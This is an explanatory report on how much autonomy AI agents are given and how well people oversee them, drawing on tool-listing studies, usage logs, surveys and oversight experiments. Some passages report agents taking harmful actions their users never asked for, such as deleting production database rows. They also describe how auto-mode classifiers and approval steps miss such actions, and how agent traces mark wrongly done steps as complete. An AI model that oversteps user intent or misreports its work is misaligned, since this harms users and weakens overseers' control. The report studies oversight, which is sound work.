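Downloads are concentrated in a few servers. On npm, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, and on PyPI another 13 account for 43%. The overall trend could shift noticeably if the model misclassified one of the most popular servers, or if one popular browser tool changed how it installs.

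Stein compared the downloads with uses recorded by Smithery, which include uses of servers that run online and need no download. IT tools made up about 80% of uses there, compared with 90% of downloads. The appendix gives lower Smithery figures, 65% for servers and 75% for tools. IT comes first by every count, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Smithery's data has no monthly breakdown, so it can't confirm the rise in action tools.

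The study includes the caveat that downloads may mostly show what developers try out, not what companies use routinely. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, presents the study less cautiously, as a way to understand the tasks agents perform today.

Public listings omit private tools. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software engineering newsletter, reports that use of companies' internal MCP servers outpaces use of public ones. The gap may widen as agents write more of their own tools. The share of new public servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein expects public listings to become useless for monitoring if agents start building tools as needed, since nobody would have a reason to publish them.

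### A larger map with a different result

A later study seems to contradict the finding that software development dominates. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 1,328,233 tools from 17 marketplaces. Only 15% of the tools they could classify fully were for software development, and they concluded that MCP had expanded beyond that field.

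Much of the disagreement probably comes from the categories. Stein has one broad IT category that also includes search and security tools. Tang and colleagues divide similar tools among several domains, including software development, infrastructure, web and data. Infrastructure alone adds another 11%. The later study also covers far more servers, many of them from Chinese marketplaces, and extracts the tools from source code instead of READMEs.

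The two percentages for published tools don't show what agents do most, because a tool that nobody has installed counts as much as a popular one. Tang and colleagues did not measure downloads or distinguish between tools that read and tools that act, so their results neither confirm nor refute the rise from 27% to 65%.

Public tool listings show that the number of tools exaggerates the range of agents' powers. For example, 18 tools from different servers all send an email through Gmail, and an agent with access to ten of them could do no more than an agent with one. The 953,172 tools that were fully classified fell into 58,915 distinct capabilities.

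### Scoring autonomy from code

Tool listings show what an agent could do, but the code that connects the model to its tools can also show whether a person must approve an action first. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a 2024 workshop paper by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposed a way to score this code, and Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) published the full version under the same title. An evaluator reads the code without running the agent, which is cheaper than a live test and can't cause an accident.

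They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers scored each application on five attributes, each with three levels. The first two attributes in the table concern impact (what the system can affect), and the other three concern oversight.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level (of 10) |
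|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the machine it runs on | 7 |
| Orchestration | Developer fixes how agents interact | No limit on interactions | 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 |

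Scorers look for particular settings, such as AutoGen's `human_input_mode`, which can be ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER. An agent set to ALWAYS asks for human input after every step, while one set to NEVER doesn't wait for any. Even ALWAYS doesn't guarantee that a person responds at each step, because a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay.

Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that a framework's makers considerably influence how much oversight the products built with it have. One application, Composio, repeatedly overrode the default of running code in a closed container and ran it directly on the user's machine instead.

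The scorers agreed substantially overall, with a kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was only 0.30 on actions, because developers can add custom tools that are hard to spot. Systems with several agents are also hard to grade. Cihon and colleagues write that one agent in an application called Dream Team needs a person while the others work alone. Under their rules, this mixture belongs at the middle level, but their table puts Dream Team at the highest.

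### Does the code wait for a person?

The difference between an agent that asks and one that doesn't can be a single condition. In simplified form, the wholesaler's refund agent could run either of these programs:

```
# Without approval
run(refund_request)

# With approval
if user_approves(refund_request):
    run(refund_request)
```

In the first program, the model's request is enough to send the money. The second shows the request to the employee and sends the refund only if she accepts it. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) reports both patterns in real software. NextChat logs the request and passes it straight to the tool. ChatMCP opens a window that the user can close only by allowing or cancelling the call.

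Researchers used GPT-5 mini to look for user controls over agents' tools in 1,723 open-source applications on GitHub, each with at least 10 stars. In a manual check of 30 applications, 96.5% of the model's definite answers were right. Only 37.2% of the applications had a step that blocks a tool until the user approves it, while 77.2% let users decide in advance which servers or tools the agent may use. Twenty percent had neither control.

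These figures don't mean that people leave most agents unsupervised. About 31% of the applications are infrastructure or tools for building and testing AI systems, where an approval window may make little sense. Majeed and colleagues also count each application once, however many users it has, and exclude commercial products with private code.

An approval step in the code doesn't prove that a person supervises the agent either. The application 5ire lets users allow a tool once, always or never, and Majeed and colleagues cite it as an example of required approval. If the wholesaler's employee chose "always" for the refund tool, 5ire would stop prompting her to approve refunds, and its public code would not show that she had made that choice.

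## What usage logs show about autonomy in practice

The company that supplies an agent's model can often see information that isn't in the public code, because it can log each tool call and the conversation around it. Anthropic used such logs in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) to study how much freedom people give agents.

The study draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which thousands of other companies use to build agents on Claude. Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's separate API requests into one session, so it had to judge each call separately. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish, but this is a single product and people use it overwhelmingly for programming.

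To protect privacy, Anthropic had Claude classify the conversations instead of having staff read them. For an API call, Claude received the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, then estimated how complex the task was, how risky the action was and whether a person was involved. Anthropic checked these labels against internal data where it could. Outsiders have access to even less data. In a pilot with external researchers, Anthropic shared only aggregated results and kept the raw conversations on its own servers.

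### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Almost every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that turn length fell because newcomers changed the mix of users and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work.

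Turn length is a rough measure of autonomy because it can shrink even when the user delegates just as much. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and so does an agent that splits the work among several subagents.

Stanford researchers found similar turn lengths in logs collected independently of Anthropic. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a tool that publishes their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. These developers are early adopters who agreed to work in public, so they may not be typical either, but their logs show the same pattern of many short turns and a few very long ones.

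### Why auto-approval and interruptions rise together

New users of Claude Code (fewer than 50 sessions) turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because approving each command and interrupting are alternative ways to oversee an agent. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to rename 200 scanned invoices, and it picks the wrong date format. A new user who approves every command sees the format in the first request and refuses it, so there is nothing to interrupt. An experienced user with auto-approve on gets no request, so he presses stop when he notices the wrong names appearing in the folder, and the log records an interruption.

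Anthropic interprets the figures as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. The rise in interruptions could have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The data covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Someone who uses an agent that heavily may have trusted it more in the first week than an occasional user ever will.

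Some interruptions don't reflect vigilance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users did not interrupt roughly 91% of turns, and the logs don't record whether they were watching during those turns.

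SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington project, measured how long stopped agents wait for a user's reply. About 80% of waits in Claude sessions and 70% in Codex sessions ended within five minutes. These short waits suggest that users may be nearby while an agent works, but they don't show whether users followed what it did before stopping.

Users also do much of their oversight after a turn has ended, which a count of interruptions misses. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code's users interrupted only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, but responded to about 46% of its turns with a correction, a rejection or a failure report. Checking afterwards works well for software because a developer can test the code before adopting it, but it would work badly for the wholesaler's refunds because the money leaves the account during the turn.

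The two studies differ on how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers these questions a safeguard in their own right, though it acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments. In the Stanford data, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Differences in users or counting methods could explain the gap. Until it is explained, there is less reason to rely on an agent's questions as a safeguard than Anthropic's figures alone suggest.

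### Users approve 97% of requests

When Claude Code does ask for permission, people nearly always grant it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of requests. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve commands without reading them. If 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer would also accept 97. Anthropic nevertheless suspects that many users approve commands by reflex, noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The comparison is suggestive, but a plan is easier to disagree with than a single command, and rejecting one may only mean that the user wants something changed. Distinguishing care from habit would require knowing how many of the approved commands a careful reviewer would have refused.

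Claude Code runs many commands without asking the user. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a request, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The February figures for full auto-approve therefore understate how often Claude Code acts without asking, because a session outside that category may still include dozens of commands covered by a standing rule.

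Anthropic has since changed the default. From 14 August, it planned to start new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. Auto mode replaces most of a person's approvals with those of a second AI model. As Anthropic describes it, the process has four steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, but auto mode ignores rules that would let the agent run any code it likes.
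2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. For everything else, a classifier checks the tool call against what the user asked for. A quick first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass looks again at whatever the first one flagged.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it has to go back to the user.

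In Anthropic's early tests, auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, but it missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was an improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully reviewed every action.

Anthropic examined logs from later use, covering sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Harmful actions were less common in auto mode than with manual approval. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode the share was 2.4%. But users had chosen the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task, and a model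 graded the harm. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is in general.

The new default also makes future logs harder to compare with those from February. Users who turned on auto-approve in 2025 had decided to trust the agent, but those who now work without approvals may never have opened the settings.

### A person in the loop for 73% of tool calls

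The API data covers a far wider range of agents than Claude Code.

| Measure | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A person apparently in the loop in some way | 73% |
| Some human involvement, on tasks of minimal complexity | 87% |
| Some human involvement, on tasks of high complexity | 67% |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% |
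| Software engineering | nearly 50% |

The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was almost always right when it said no person was involved, but it sometimes said a person was involved when none was. This happened because a transcript can include text by someone who isn't directing the agent. If an agent screens customers' comments for insults, for example, every transcript contains a customer's writing, but the customer isn't steering the agent or even aware of it.

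Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. In a footnote, it gives 80% as the upper bound for tool calls with direct human oversight, but that figure also includes calls by agents whose only safeguard is restricted permissions, so the 73% figure is the tighter bound.

The 73% figure is an upper bound only for the oversight that appears in the transcript. If the wholesaler built its refund agent on the API and a clerk released each payment in the accounting software the next morning, the agent would look entirely unsupervised to Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see such later checks. The true share could be higher than 73% because of these checks or lower because of Claude's errors, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

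The drop from 87% to 67% matters more than either number alone because it means people are less involved where the work is harder to check. Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Irreversible actions made up only 0.8% of the sample, but that is still about 8,000 tool calls. Anthropic's example of such an action is sending an email to a customer. A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody notices it in time to reverse it.

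Claude scored each call for risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, which seems low for an agent that handles money, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Few groups scored high on both. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest actions were security tests. But to protect privacy, it also removed any group of actions that came from only a few customers, so a rare and dangerous use would not appear in the results.

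### Counting calls instead of deployments

Because Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, an agent that makes many calls counts for more than one that makes few. The effect can be large. For example, 100 companies might have one agent each. In 99 of them, the agent drafts customer replies for an employee to check and makes 10 tool calls a day. In the other, the agent compares competitors' prices all night with nobody watching and makes 1,000 calls.

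| | Supervised | Unsupervised | Share supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| Tool calls | 990 | 1,000 | about 50% |

Both percentages are correct. A regulator would need the first to know how many companies supervise their agents, and the second to know how much of what agents do is supervised. Anthropic's 73% is of the second kind, so it doesn't mean that 73% of companies keep a person in the loop.

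The share of supervised calls could overstate or understate the share of supervised deployments. If the single busy agent were a closely supervised programming assistant and the other 99 ran unsupervised, about 50% of calls would again be supervised, but only 1% of deployments would be. Anthropic notes that its method overrepresents work with long chains of calls, such as repeated edits to code. That probably inflates the share of software engineering too, since a programming task can need hundreds of calls and a restaurant booking only a few.

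### Claude Code's entry beside its logs

The logs show roughly how people use the settings that the Index records for Claude Code.

| Field in the Index entry | What the logs add |
|---|---|
| Autonomy from L1 to L4, with an auto-approve mode | Full auto-approve in about 20% of new users' sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions |
| Permission for commands and for editing files | Users grant 97% of requests, and many have rules that prevent requests |
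| The user can pause or stop the agent at any time | Users interrupt about 5% to 9% of turns |
| A summary of the model's reasoning and a list of tasks | Nothing on whether users read them |

When Staufer and colleagues compiled the entry, even among the most experienced users, more than half of sessions ran without full auto-approve, the upper end of the autonomy range.

The logs don't record the autonomy level of each session, and approval settings are a poor guide to it. For example, a user who auto-approves every action but replies to the agent every 45 seconds works with it much as an L2 collaborator or L3 consultant would.

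### Other companies, other uses

Software dominates Anthropic's figures partly because of what Anthropic sells. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Perplexity's Comet between July and October 2025 and classified all the requests that a random sample of 100,000 users made to the agent. Programming was not among the most common subtopics. Productivity accounted for 36% of requests, learning 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. Of all requests, 55% were for personal purposes.

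Comet can buy goods and trade shares, but three of its five most common tasks were searching for products, searching for research and summarising research, where a mistake does little harm unless the user acts on it. The study covered who used the agent, how much and for what, so it doesn't show how closely people watched it. It also ended just before Perplexity began rolling out the update that reportedly added approval steps.

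Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, paired sessions in which users had typed nearly identical requests into Perplexity's newer product, Computer, and its search tool. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search. A session can include several requests, so the 26 minutes are not comparable with the 45-second median turn in Claude Code. A larger share of Computer users' follow-up requests went to checking and extending the results.

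In a newsletter summary also titled *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang adds that users were no more likely to abandon a long run in Computer than a short search, and takes this as a sign that they largely trust the agent to finish. They could equally have been busy with something else.

OpenAI has published the most detail on people who run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of people who used Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work, in the week before 11 June 2026. Outside OpenAI, 67.4% of users with business accounts and 63.9% of users with personal accounts never ran two agents at the same time, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. At some point that week, 28.6% of the staff ran five or more at once.

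The median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the recent total was about 71 hours a day with overlapping work added together, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. Oversight at this intensity depends on permissions set beforehand and checks on the finished work. The study does not show how good those checks are, because it measured output, task size, running time, parallel work and the use of stored instructions, but not approvals or interruptions.

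OpenAI's staff are an unusual group, as Johnston and colleagues stress. They have no usage limits, get training and know the models well. All the company studies, including Anthropic's, also share a weakness, since each company's own employees or paid contractors analysed its products.

### Could agents handle more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes from three pieces of evidence that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". First, the longest turns grew steadily, whereas they would have jumped with each new model if the model's ability were the only limit on autonomy. Second, among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Third, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, estimated that Claude Opus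 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but even the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes.

The comparison with METR is the weakest of the three because the two figures measure different things. METR's five hours is how long a human would need for the task, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If Claude Code takes 20 minutes to do a job that would take an engineer five hours, METR would count it as a five-hour task and Anthropic's log would show a 20-minute turn. Some of the 42-minute turns may therefore have involved tasks that would take a human well over five hours. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, yet still infers from them that people give models less latitude than the models could handle.

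METR's figure is also the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, in tests where failure has no consequences. A developer whose company loses money when the database goes down has good reason not to delegate a task with those odds unless she can check the result. The same reservations apply to the newer METR estimate of 12 hours that Baumann and colleagues cite.

The other two arguments are better but not conclusive. Users switch to a new model gradually, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so the plot could hide some of the effect of a new release. New models also came out while Anthropic's staff were intervening less. If those models caused both the higher success rate and the drop in interventions, people were adjusting their trust to what the agent could do, which hardly shows that they trusted it too little.

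The OpenAI data allows a fairer comparison because it estimates task size in human working time, as METR does. A model estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request in a sample from personal accounts. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. For requests of at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

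Such estimates are imprecise. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tested a similar method against 34 human estimates and found that the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of them. An "eight-hour" task could therefore take anywhere from about three hours to three working days. A constant error would change the level but could not by itself produce a twelvefold rise. The data suggest that a growing minority of users delegate at least one very large task a month, but the requests don't show whether the agents completed these tasks.

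The difference in use between OpenAI's staff and its customers is probably the best evidence for an overhang. Johnston and colleagues argue that use would be similar wherever the same model is available if it depended only on what the model can do. Staff and customers use it differently, so many customers could presumably delegate more than they do now.

In the Stanford data, code changes with more than 99% of lines written by the agent introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.15 when the developer and agent wrote the code together, and 0.12 when the developer wrote all of it. The agent's autonomy may not be the only cause, because developers choose which projects to hand over and may be less careful with throwaway ones. But the developers had accepted these changes into their projects, in many cases after correcting the agent.

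## What surveys, interviews and experiments show about human oversight

Usage logs show that Claude Code's users approve nearly every request, but not how many of the approved actions were mistakes. Researchers can measure this in experiments, where they know in advance which of the agent's results are wrong. Surveys and interviews show how teams that build their own agents decide when a person has to step in, which both logs and experiments miss.

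### Most surveyed agents take ten steps or fewer

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their most cited finding is that 68% of agents take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes.

The survey drew 306 valid responses, but only 86 described a system in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so each result is based on even fewer answers.

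| Finding | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 68% of systems take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey answers |
| 47% take fewer than 5 steps | The same 60 answers |
| 74% have people evaluate the agent's output | 31 survey answers |
| 80% follow a workflow that developers laid out beforehand | 20 interviewed teams |
| 75% do without a formal benchmark | 20 interviewed teams |

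The 68% therefore represents about 41 systems and the 74% represents 23. Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, and 52% also had an AI model judge the output. In the interviews, teams described experts validating answers during development as well as in daily use, so the 74% doesn't mean that a person checks every result.

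Pan and colleagues recruited survey respondents through a summit and an online course on agents at the University of California, Berkeley, an industry meetup, and social networks such as LinkedIn and Discord. For the interviews, they started with teams they knew professionally, then searched more widely. They acknowledge that respondents probably skew towards their own networks. People who attend a summit on agents may well be better informed than the average developer, but it is hard to say whether that makes them more cautious or more adventurous.

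### Why teams limit their agents

The interviewed teams limit autonomy mainly because they can't otherwise make their agents reliable. Agents don't always plan the same task in the same way, and outside programming there is often no quick, automatic way to check whether a result is right. One team's agent prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, and the team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost. The agent therefore looks up the coverage, reviews the medical necessity and identifies risks in a fixed sequence. It completes each step on its own but can't change the order or the goal.

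Other teams restrict what the agent can do. One agent that investigates faults in live systems can only read data and write a report, and engineers make the repairs. Several teams released their agents to employees first, because mistakes do less harm inside the company and an expert is usually nearby. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely, and that agent runs in a closed environment with strict automated checks.

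An agent that takes few steps may still run without anyone watching. Fifteen of the 20 systems can run in the background, and some process requests in hourly or overnight batches. In these cases, people check the work afterwards.

Pan and colleagues suggest that keeping a person in the loop may remain a design principle even as models improve. Their data can't show whether this is true, because it covers a single period, when the best models available to the teams included Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Teams that limited agents to ten steps because of those models' errors may have raised the limit since.

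### How short runs fit with high autonomy levels

Staufer and colleagues rated enterprise platforms as high as L5 for autonomy, which seems to conflict with a survey in which most agents soon need a person to step in. Much of the difference comes from what each study covers. The Index describes ready-made products and excludes agents that companies use only internally, while 17 of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues had built their own software around the model.

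The Index also records available autonomy, while the survey respondents described systems they had built, so their answers are closer to exercised autonomy. But these answers are the developers' own accounts, and nobody compared them with logs.

The survey closed only two months before the Index's cutoff date, so timing probably matters less for this comparison than for anyone using the 68% today. OpenAI's data on Codex showed users delegating much larger tasks in May 2026 than in December 2025.

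Neither the number of steps nor the length of a run measures an agent's autonomy level. The furniture wholesaler's refund agent needs only four tool calls, but it runs at L5 if nobody approves any of them.

### What developers do when they supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The researchers worked for Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. The researchers had hoped for a broader group, but developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality.

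The developers described work at four stages.

| Stage | What developers do | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Write standing instructions, set limits, list things the agent may never delete | They know little about how the agent works and feel they have little control over it |
| Planning | Draft a plan with the agent, split the job into small pieces, supply some of the code | They can't tell how much detail the agent needs |
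| While the agent works | Glance at the log, stop the agent if it runs unusually long | The agent's stated reasons can be wrong, and it rarely recovers after a correction |
| Afterwards | Read the changes, run tests, ask for repairs | They didn't write the code, and each repair means another review |

The interviewed developers put most of their effort into planning and the final review. They rarely watched an agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that experienced users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. One possible explanation is that these developers gave their agents small tasks, so they could wait for the result. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that longer tasks might require a different approach.

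The amount of review depended on the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes meant only for a demonstration.

Reviewing everything takes more time than most developers have, so they relied on four rules of thumb:

- If the plan is good, the agent's work is probably good too.
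- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
- A quick look at the result or the agent's summary is enough to spot problems.
- In an unfamiliar area, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations, not laziness, and each saves a great deal of time. But they all fail when a mistake looks plausible. The last is the riskiest, because developers check less where they are least able to notice an error. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and judged that the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both agents run on the same model or on models with similar weaknesses.

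### When the tests pass but the code is wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) in effect tested the rule that code is correct if it passes its checks. In the study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The researchers arranged for the agent to produce correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed a set of checks in two, and code with a silent defect in two. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants could see the requirements, read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

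Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They handed over faulty code in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

The time participants spent on a task was a better sign than their confidence of whether they had dealt with the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of review would have found the other defects.

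Participants also paused more when they fixed the defect. They spent 62% of the time not typing in those tasks, compared with 43% in the tasks where they missed it, although their overall keystroke rate didn't reliably differ. Dissanayake and colleagues think they may have been reading or reasoning during these pauses. If so, a log of clicks and messages is a poor record of supervision, because it captures almost none of the careful reading. Eye movements and heart measurements weren't reliable signs of successful oversight either.

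Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six members. Experience with agents made no measurable difference to the fix rate. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in a billing task but only 8% of those in the hardest task.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence barely changed. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so this short-lived effect still needs to be tested in further research.

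Two thirds of the tasks contained an error, and participants wore eye-tracking glasses. Both conditions would tend to make people more careful than usual, so developers who see long runs of correct code might well catch fewer defects. But developers at work usually know their project better, and a colleague may also review the code.

### A clearer trace made people surer

Programmers can at least run the code an agent writes, but people who ask an agent to find information on the web often have only the answer and the execution trace. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied how well people can check such a trace. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays each step in text and screenshots. Users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions, so an inventory would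 record it as having many controls.

In the initial study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent hadn't found the children's price and had estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

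The researchers then tested three ways of summarising a finished run with 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part before. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, much as the developers tended to judge the work by the plan.

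For the final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace, highlighted the relevant passages and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

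| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (of 48) | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong answers recognised (of 24) | 13 | 13 |
| Correct answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants didn't catch more errors with the new display. They found errors somewhat faster and no longer rejected correct answers, but they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

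The study had only 12 participants, so its results are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain, and the rise in misplaced confidence only just exceeds what chance could explain. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

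The checklist's design may explain part of the false confidence. The researchers ticked off a requirement whenever the agent's trace recorded it as complete, so a participant could see a green tick beside a step that the agent had got wrong. Any summary based on an agent's own account of its work has this weakness.

### Planning prevents more than watching corrects

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four strategies. The strategies differed in how users delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved.

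Agents took problematic actions less often under strategies built around a plan. However, once such an action was visible, users weren't correspondingly better at stopping or correcting it. Whether they intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that their judgement was needed. Participants' own ratings favoured no strategy overall.

These results support the developers who focus on planning. They also suggest that an approval request is most useful when it makes the risk obvious. "Pay €180 to a shop that already received a refund yesterday?" gives the user a reason to refuse, while "Submit this form?" gives little information. In the experiments so far, planning and slowing down have helped people avoid errors, while more information about the agent's steps has mostly made them feel more confident.

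### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

In their August position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem gets worse over time because supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. They cite the interviews with developers as evidence, but Passi also co-wrote that study, so the two papers are not independent. Their argument has four steps, some better supported than others.

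It begins with the need for people to supervise agents while they run, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance and a review of the finished output misses some errors. The silent defects and the aquarium prices confirm that reviews miss errors, but they don't show that live supervision would catch more, since the aquarium participants could watch the agent's browser as it worked. Live supervision matters most where checking the output afterward would be too late, as with the wholesaler's refunds.

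The argument next claims that supervising today's agents is too demanding. Users have to pursue their own goals, judge each request for approval and follow a long, fast stream of output, and after many requests they stop reading them closely. The findings support this claim well. Developers in the interviews skimmed or skipped the agent's reasoning, and participants in the trace studies found the record long and repetitive.

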